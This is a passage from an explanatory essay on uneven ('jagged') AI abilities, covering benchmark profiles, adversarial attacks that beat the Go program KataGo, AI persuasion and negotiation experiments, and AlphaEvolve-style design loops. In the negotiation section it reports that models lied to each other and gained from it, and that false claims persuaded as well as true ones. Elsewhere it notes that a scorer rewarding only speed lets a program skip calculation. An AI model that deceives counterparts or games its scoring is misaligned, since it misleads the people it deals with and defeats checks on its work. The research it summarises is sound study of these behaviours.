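| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini's J fell from about 1.50, which is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, to 0.91, which is (2.29 − 0.47)/2. By this calculation Gemini became smoother, because it improved more at the puzzles than at maths.

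Two tasks can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. The maths test also left little room for improvement. Perfect scores would give a z of 2.50 in maths and 1.57 on the puzzles, for a J of 0.47. Gemini would therefore have looked less jagged as it approached full marks on both tests, regardless of any changes in its other abilities. The human baselines also differ, because the maths figures describe expert contestants and the puzzle figures describe ordinary crowd workers. Most adults would score much lower than 6.24 in maths, so using a typical-adult baseline for both tasks would make the model look more jagged.

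Clipping is especially misleading for superhuman systems. Suppose a system is 20 standard deviations above people at programming and 4 above them at negotiation. With a limit of 3, both scores become 3 and J is 0, as if the system were equally good at both. Raising the limit would help only if the tests could measure ability that far above the human range, and few can.

### Ten abilities in 2025

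*A Definition of AGI* scores a model out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
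| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The low marks for speed are surprising, given how fast computers are. Both models read, wrote and did simple sums quickly, but scored zero on the other seven parts of the speed test, which include reaction times and moving a pointer. On memory retrieval, both got most of the marks for fluency but none for avoiding invented facts.

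GPT-5's total score is more than double GPT-4's, but its profile is slightly more uneven. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points to 3.1. These figures use raw points rather than z-scores, so they aren't values of J. Still, the change is in the opposite direction from the Gemini example, and a different list of tasks might reverse it again.

Which of these gaps have closed since 2025 is hard to tell, because the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Related tests suggest that visual abilities have improved a lot. When ClockBench came out, The Decoder reported that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. The later score of 50.1% roughly halves that gap. Gemini's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles also rose, from 41% to 98%.

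### Where the data runs thin

People have written far more about some subjects than others, so a language model's training data is patchy. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what patchy coverage would do to reliability. In his model, possible tasks lie along a line and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two known points, a and b, it has to interpolate, and the variance of its error at a task x is

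(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The AI's error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, so it can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge on pylons, where safe 2-metre spans alternate with dangerous 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users can run into an AI's weak spots more often than an average score suggests. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scale makes AI more reliable on average without making it more even.

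That is true of the ratio between the spans, but the ratio may stop mattering. A walker who can tolerate spans of up to 4 metres couldn't trust the original bridge but can trust all of the new one. Gans's conclusion also depends on new pylons following the same irregular pattern as the old ones, but developers who know where a gap is can fill it deliberately.

### What a program can mark

In some fields, developers can train models with verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can check. A model attempts a maths problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful methods more likely. No program can mark a condolence letter in this way. If developers rely heavily on such training, models should become better at maths and programming than at tact and judgment.

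The jump from 4 to 10 in mathematics between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fits this explanation, since developers began using verifiable rewards much more heavily in those years. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Morris and colleagues raise the explanation only as a possibility.

Models can be bad at a skill even when their answers are easy to check. In 2025 they were terrible at reading clocks, although a program could draw a million clock faces and mark their answers perfectly. Easy checking makes improvement possible, but somebody has to decide that the skill is worth training. That may help explain why scores on ClockBench rose so quickly once there was a public test.

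### A limited budget

Developers also have limited computing power and time to spend on training. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, model what follows from this. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on the training material. Shu and Wei define the share of a step that goes to ability i as

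Eᵢ = |effect of the step on ability i| / Σⱼ |effect of the step on ability j|

Each ability gets a share of training's effect, and the shares add up to 1. Shu and Wei prove that, under their assumptions, the gains must end up uneven if a few abilities keep getting most of the effect. Suppose only a minor part of the training objective, with 1% of the main objective's weight, rewards long-range planning. If the main objective does nothing for planning, planning will improve about a hundred times more slowly than it would at full weight.

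Shu and Wei present the theory without experiments, and some of the competition it describes between abilities follows from the definition, because shares of a fixed total can't all rise. In practice, one kind of training can improve several abilities at once. Shu and Wei allow for this by measuring how much a change that helps one ability also helps another.

The evidence suggests that progress in one skill often helps with others, though developers' priorities still matter. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, so models that were better at one were usually better at the other. Part of this correlation may arise because newer models tend to be better at everything. Laboratories changed their priorities between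 releases. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, moved from models relatively strong in science to models relatively strong in coding.

### What people don't write down

Some abilities leave few traces in the data. A mathematician publishes her finished proof but leaves out the wrong approach she tried first and why she gave it up. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses its title as a term for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. These include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, lifelong learning, finding new explanations, and understanding other people and their emotions.

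Researchers gave three frontier models from late 2025 ten attempts each to build a web app for practising chess endgames, with three positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. The app's code already included a chess library that could have caught the mistake. When the researchers repeatedly gave feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept trying the approach that had failed.

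Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may manage this particular task, so they also look at long tasks in general. They describe how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Here t is how long the task would take a skilled person, and T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure is the same at every moment, k is 1. If the risk falls as the work goes on, perhaps because the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, k is smaller. They estimate k at about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. For a task ten times as long as T, those values give a success rate of about 4% for models and 20% for people, compared with 0.1% if the risk were constant.

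T rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase, but k hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues infer that models now make fewer mistakes at each step but have not learned to recover from them as people do. The human figure might instead reflect differences between people, since it pools many of them. A group in which some fail early and others can finish almost anything would produce a similar curve even if nobody recovered from a mistake.

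Standard tests may also help hide these weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort 37 benchmarks from the launches of three frontier models and found that hardly any tested the abilities on their list, though this result depends partly on one model's judgment. Not all tests show that models are weak in these areas. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for working out what other people know and believe.

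The proposed remedy is to train models on records of people thinking, such as eye movements, brain recordings and descriptions of their reasoning as they work. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. Training on this data would be a good test of the theory, because if it helped no more than the same amount of extra text, missing records of thought would probably not be the main problem.

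### Starting again every time

*A Definition of AGI* gives these models a zero for storing long-term memories because developers set their parameters in training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model can use what is in the current conversation, but it doesn't learn from it. The test includes requests such as recalling yesterday's discussion or formatting a balance sheet by a standard agreed earlier in the week. Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by attaching notes or very long documents, but processing them takes a lot of computation.

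People can often fix a weakness by practising. Mineault and colleagues point out that a teenager learns to drive in about a dozen hours, while models need retraining on huge datasets to learn new information. A model's other weaknesses therefore last longer. An accountant who misreads a client's unusual invoices will usually get them right after a few corrections. A model without lasting memory may make the same mistake next month, and so may every copy of it.

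The difference matters most in jobs that depend on local knowledge, such as who in an office really makes the decisions, and much less when each task is self-contained. A model can prove a theorem without remembering the last one it proved, which may be another reason AI's mathematical ability is so far ahead of its other abilities.

### Beaten by a bad player

An AI can be far better than people at a task and still make elementary mistakes at it. Go programs have been superhuman for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. Amateurs could beat this new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

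The attacker lured the Go program KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones, whereas a human player would have seen the danger easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo had probably seen few such rings, because it had learned mostly by playing against itself and sensible players rarely create them.

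*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training the program on examples of the trap, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same trap.

These attackers had to train against KataGo to find its weakness, so ordinary opponents might never have come across it. How much such blind spots matter therefore depends on whether anybody is looking for them. Predicting a protein's shape involves no opponent, but if an AI bargained with business rivals or foreign governments, they would have good reason to search for its flaws, and any flaw they found could probably be exploited in every copy.

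### Strange, specialised or unfinished?

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system a "savant" if it is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on her work in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to develop "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field. They reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Such a ranking would require listing the kinds of task, weighting each one and combining the scores, and equally reasonable weights could give a very different result. People also look more general than they are because they write the list and tend to leave out tasks no human can do, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their head.

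If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we can't conclude from a silly mistake that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it is good at much else. But their argument doesn't show how weak a future system's worst abilities will be. For example, a system could be far better than people at negotiation and almost unimaginably better at chip design. Such a system would be strange, but it would still be a superintelligence if its other abilities were also far better than people's.

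*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues in favor of uneven abilities. It argues that a specialist will beat a generalist when resources are limited, and gives AlphaFold as its main example. It proposes that researchers stop aiming for general intelligence and aim for a system that can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly the system learns.

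The paper supports this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is a weak argument against a system meant for human purposes, because nearly all possible problems are patternless and nobody needs them solved. Useful tasks have a lot in common, and the paper accepts that learning several related tasks together can help. A general system could also match specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, as the paper acknowledges, and it would still look general to its users.

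Specialisation also does not easily explain the results in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a version of a general model, scored 35 while working entirely in ordinary language.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objects that people are general, because a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* replies that people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the dispute is largely about whether "general" should describe what a mind could do in principle or what it can do in a lifetime.

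Others expect the gaps to close as general ability rises. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they acknowledge that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. The rapid gains in reading clocks and solving visual puzzles support the view that the gaps will close. The Go results count against it, because KataGo had a blind spot despite being far stronger than any human. However, a more general system might be able to study its own defeats and decide what to practise, which KataGo couldn't do.

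How long a gap lasts probably depends on its cause. Developers can fix poor clock reading by generating more images of clocks for training. Weak long-term memory may require a new method, but once someone finds it, models could improve at many kinds of work. A shortage of feedback is harder to overcome, because even a system that remembered everything and learned quickly would have only a few real examples of something like land reform to learn from.

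## Could an AI be superhuman in dealing with people?

Dealing with people takes several skills, and some give much quicker feedback than others. An experimenter can measure a change of opinion within fifteen minutes, but a client may need years to find out whether an adviser deserved her trust. Partly for this reason, the evidence is good on how well AI persuades strangers, mixed on how well it negotiates and reads people, and very limited on whether it can keep their trust.

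### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released June 2026 and since revised) compares AI models with people who are good at persuasion. In four experiments, the AI models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Their partner was either a human stranger or a frontier model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could measure how much ratings shift without any attempt to change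 them.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world debating champions:

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
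| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | a further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

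The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. The leads over debaters in the table come from slightly different calculations. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

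Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. The largest effect was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates pull extreme results towards the group average, because each person had only a few conversations. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would usually count as significant, but luck alone would produce about 16. The AI was therefore superhuman at this task compared with the people tested, though the researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

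### Winning by typing faster

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI's replies as short and slow as a debater's, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

Longer replies can contain more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Each doubling of the number of claims goes with roughly the same gain in persuasion. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, and going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If claims were the only cause, each doubling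 would therefore add roughly 2.6 points.

A future model couldn't keep doubling the number for long, because the AI is already writing about as much as people have time to read. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which takes an average reader around seven minutes, or half of the conversation. A much better persuader would have to choose better arguments, and this experiment doesn't show how much better they could be.

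Facts may not be the whole explanation either. The reported improvement from coaching implies that the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they did as well as a restricted AI that made 12, so they seem to have got more out of each claim. In one of the paper's calculations, people were 1.4 points ahead of AI for the same number of claims, though that difference could also be chance.

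In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality. The distinction won't matter to a political campaign, but it affects which human baseline is fair. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign team with a file of prepared answers could have supplied facts much faster, and nobody has shown that the AI would beat such a team.

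An AI's speed should also matter less in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk at around 150, and an AI can't talk much faster than that and still be understood. If the AI's advantage comes from speed, a good speaker should be able to close much of the gap out loud. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. They cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, but those studies don't show what happens when both sides can talk.

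### Are trained persuaders near the ceiling?

The fourth experiment measured how much money people gave to charity. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

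These results are evidence against the idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is a different task. Someone who changes her mind about a British policy loses nothing by it, and someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity may be glad she did. A test of their prediction would have to give people a real reason to resist, such as a large sum they could keep unless the persuader talked them out of it. Without such a test, these results don't refute the narrower claim, but the AI's advantage over trained persuaders at easier tasks makes it less likely to be true.

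The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might make the effects last longer, but the experiments didn't test this.

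The AI's lead was clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers checked, such as different ages and political views. But all the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas a doorstep canvasser first has to persuade people to listen.

### Dividing the pie

A negotiator has to get an agreement from somebody who wants something different. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students on a business school's negotiation course bargain by text with GPT-5. They scored each deal by how much better off it left each side than walking away would have. If a deal is worth u to one side and walking away is worth b, that side's share of the joint gain, or pie, is

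share = (u − b) / (sum of u − b for both sides)

Suppose a seller will accept anything above £400,000 for a building and a buyer will pay up to £500,000. They are bargaining over the £100,000 between those limits, and at a price of £440,000 the buyer gets 60% of it.

In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 won an average of 60.3% of the value being divided. The researchers balanced who spoke first, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may have helped it. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several issues to settle, students got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both sides played both roles in these negotiations. The students had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had a harness that helped it keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round.

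In these results, GPT-5 did better than trained students at haggling over a price and about as well as them when there were several issues to trade. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that such students negotiate about as well as professionals, so the students are a reasonable baseline, though the best individual negotiators are much better.

Negotiators can also increase their joint gain by conceding on the issues that matter more to the other side. In a separate job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, or 90% with the harness. Copies of one model may interpret each other unusually well, so GPT-5 might not find good trades as well with a person.

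### Giving it all away

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In one of its two tasks, an AI agent buys a product on a user's behalf from another AI agent. A score of 1 means that the buyer got all the gains from the deal, and 0 means that the seller did. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed nearly every deal but scored at or near zero. Telling GPT-5.4 to advocate for the user raised its score by only 0.12.

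Carelessness explains some of this. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor argued for its user in 95% of the negotiations. The other models followed a sensible procedure about 90% of the time and still got a bad price. They did better at the other task, arranging meetings, but on average settled for times closer to what the other side wanted.

The test's design helps explain why the results differ so much from those with business students. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. In the property example, the seller might open at £550,000. A buyer who waits for the price to fall and accepts the first affordable offer will pay about £500,000 and score zero. That buyer closed a deal within the user's limit, so it may look successful to anyone who doesn't know how low the seller would have gone.

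Gemini 3 Flash played the seller in every negotiation and was also one of the buyers tested. When it bargained against itself, one copy took nearly everything. A difference in ability can't explain that, so the result must depend heavily on each side's role and instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests in which another model plays the opponent, since the outcome depends on which model it is. GPT-5 may also have done well partly because students resisted less than a tireless AI seller. The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters, but GPT-5's success against students doesn't contradict the failure of AI buyers against an AI seller.

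The buyers' weakness may come largely from how developers train assistants. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that training for friendliness and openness makes a model reveal its user's secrets and give way too soon. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model directly on negotiation. Before training, only 3% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, so it usually had no room to make concessions. After training, 78% were. A version trained for six kinds of negotiation scored 0.627 on average, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. Since a small model can learn this, lack of ability is probably not why large models concede. But skill in one kind of negotiation carried over mostly to others with a similar structure, so training on haggling may not help much with other kinds of bargaining.

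AI negotiators face a trade-off between reaching a deal and getting more from it, so a more aggressive model wouldn't be better at everything. In Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got less from each agreement, while dominant agents got more from the deals they made. The best balance depends on how bad it would be to end up without a deal. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and weak model, but research on human negotiators has found the same trade-off.

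### Reading the room

People usually have to judge what others want before they can influence them, and they rely heavily on faces, gestures and timing to do so. In 2025 AI was clearly worse than people at this. Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* describes a study in which volunteers watched three-second videos of two people and rated, for example, whether the pair were facing each other and whether the mood was positive. The volunteers largely agreed with each other, but none of the more than 350 AI models tested could reliably predict their ratings. However, many of those models were several years old, and the study didn't include the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

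Newer models do much better, though their abilities are uneven. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PsycheMME*, asked 17 models 1,000 questions about videos of social situations. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 86% of the answers right on average across eight skills. To get full credit in a stricter score, a model also had to support its answer with what could be seen and heard in the video:

| Skill | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
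|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing who does what to whom | 92 | 89 | 92 |
| Working out what someone thinks or feels | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Working out what support someone needs | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| Choosing what to say | 79 | 79 | 75 |
| Judging when to speak, wait or stay out of it | 48 | 41 | 33 |

Timing was the weakest skill for all 17 models. Even when they answered a timing question correctly, they gave poor evidence for their answer about half the time, compared with 8% for other multiple-choice questions. The most common answer among the eight commercial models was right on only 58% of the timing questions, even though at least one model was right on 92%, because the models often made the same mistake.

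Hu and colleagues report no human score for comparison, so it is unclear whether 86% is better or worse than a typical adult would score. The test is also easier than it looks, because a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 64% without seeing or hearing the videos, compared with 77% with all the inputs. Much of the score therefore reflects general knowledge of how people behave, which models can learn from text, rather than skill at watching them.

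Other recent tests suggest that models have trouble using what they see. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) tested how well people and models could predict whether someone would interact with a robot. Four human judges did better when they watched video than when they saw only a moving outline of the body, but several of the larger models did worse with video than with a single cropped picture. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's model for robots was 38% accurate at identifying social qualities in a conversation from the text alone, and 34% accurate when a picture was added. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) found that models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were better at recognising intentions and emotions than at working out what caused a social situation or how it might have gone differently.

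Text is much easier for models, as suggested by GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind (working out what others know and believe) in *A Definition of AGI*. But theory of mind may not be the skill that matters most. In *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026), eight models played 928 games that involved forming alliances, sharing resources and betraying each other. In each round, the models exchanged messages, predicted what the others would do, and then acted. A model's skill at predicting the others was a weaker predictor of winning than how much its messages influenced them, how predictable it was, and how well it adapted. An AI judge rated influence and no people took part, so the result may not hold for human groups. But it fits the evidence on persuasion, where AI beat people by supplying more information, even though it couldn't see the faces of the strangers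 it was talking to.

### Trust over time

Friendships, therapy and most business relationships depend on trust that builds up over many meetings. The experiments on persuasion and bargaining with people involved only one or a few encounters between strangers, and the persuasion effects had mostly disappeared within months. Microsoft acknowledges that its test leaves out long-term relationships and reputation. In the games run by Shoresh and colleagues, AI models played each other for several rounds, and being predictable helped them win, but this is weak evidence about relationships that people build over years.

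There is slightly more evidence on emotional support, but only on first impressions. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, after conversations of about ten minutes in which they were asked for money. These ratings don't show whether an AI could help somebody through a bereavement, or whether the person would still want to talk to it a year later. A better test would give comparable people either a human or an AI counsellor and follow their health and friendships for a long time.

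Some methods that help in a single conversation could destroy trust in a longer relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. But people who act on false claims may later find out that they were false.

Lying also seems to help in one-off negotiations. When models bargained with each other in the study by Zhu and colleagues, an AI judge put the rate of lying at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. A model's share of what was being divided was about 1.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in how much more it lied than its opponent. Models that the judge gave a better reputation rating tended to get less, but the judge based this rating on transcripts, and it had no effect on whether anyone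 dealt with them again.

In a lasting relationship, a reputation for lying would be damaging. Suppose a lie gains a negotiator an extra 2% of a deal's value today, but getting caught would lose her ten future deals of the same size, each of which would have given her half the value. She would lose 250 times what she gained, so lying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.4%. An AI might have even more reason to be honest, because a lie told by one copy could make people distrust every other copy. An AI that was superhuman at keeping trust might therefore do worse in some of the single conversations and deals that researchers have measured so far.

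## Could an AI be superhuman at designing technology?

An engineer can often test a new design the same day. Most successes of machine design so far have come from a simple loop that relies on such quick tests. One program proposes a design, another scores it, and the system keeps the best designs and varies them. The loop works well only if somebody can check the results easily and accurately, so the evidence that an AI could be superhuman at design is strongest for software and weakest for things like bridges.

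### Inside AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that applies this loop to computer code. A person supplies a program that works, however crudely, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Take an earlier program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
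2. Show them to a language model, with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Have the model rewrite some of the lines.
4. Run the new program on easy tests, and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. Store it in the database with its scores.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system balances a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity. If the database kept only the top scorer, every new program would be a variation on the same idea.

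In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that search for a solution, instead of the solution itself. The language model takes a lot of compute to run, but it only has to write the search program, which can then try huge numbers of candidates using little compute for each.

One of its successes was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with spare memory but no free processors can't accept another job, so the memory goes to waste. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives that machine the score

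−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take 90% of the processors and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1, because most of the memory would be left with hardly any processors to use it.

Novikov and colleagues report several such improvements to Google's own systems:

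| Task | Improvement | Previous design | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | the rule Google was using | a simulator, then measurements across all the data centres |
| Dividing up large multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts total training time by 1% | a rule by expert engineers | timing on real chips, including problem sizes kept out of the search |
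| Running attention, a central operation in language models | 32% faster | code that a compiler had already optimised | random inputs, then human experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | removed unnecessary parts | a highly optimised circuit | the chip's designers |

Google's engineers had already worked hard on the original designs, so at least the first three gains are superhuman compared with an expert team's existing work. The circuit improvement is less clearly superhuman, because other design software found it independently. These results don't show what the engineers could have achieved with more time. For the Gemini training code, AlphaEvolve took days to do what would have taken engineers months.

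Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists newer results. Quantum circuits that AlphaEvolve suggested had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and FM Logistic, a delivery company, improved its routing efficiency by 10.4%. These figures come from Google and its customers, who have an interest in reporting success. The earlier designs also varied a lot in quality, and weak ones are easier to improve. For example, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, but the earlier rate was only 14%.

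### What people still do

People choose the problem and define success, which can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their instructions and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions, because they kept discovering requirements they hadn't thought to state. For example, if the scoring rewards only speed, a program can do well by skipping half the calculation.

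Newer systems leave more of the search to the AI. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the procedure for choosing which programs to build on, and the language model only suggests changes. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs the search itself, and the system clears the agent's working memory from time to time, partly to help it find new ideas. A separate program still scores the designs. The method is also now available outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers an open-source version, and AlphaEvolve itself went on general sale in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

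### Fifty-two times faster

Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Within a year, the speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

The later models are superhuman compared with a skilled person who has a working day. An expert with a week or more would be a stronger baseline. A 52-fold improvement amounts to nearly three fourfold improvements in a row, which would take a person between 11 and 23 hours at the original pace. It would probably take much longer in practice because the easy gains come first, but the result may still be within reach of a good engineer. Anthropic also ran the test itself.

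A second example is Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs. With Claude's help, its developers ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is very fast for a large program, but a port is unusually easy to check because the new program should do what the old one does. People had also made the main design decisions years before.

Models do worse when they have to reconstruct a program with less help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and METR, which tests AI models, built a benchmark called MirrorCode in which a model can work for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56%. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines, so few people could rebuild them quickly either. Coding gains also often don't show up in finished products.

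### An argument about floor plans

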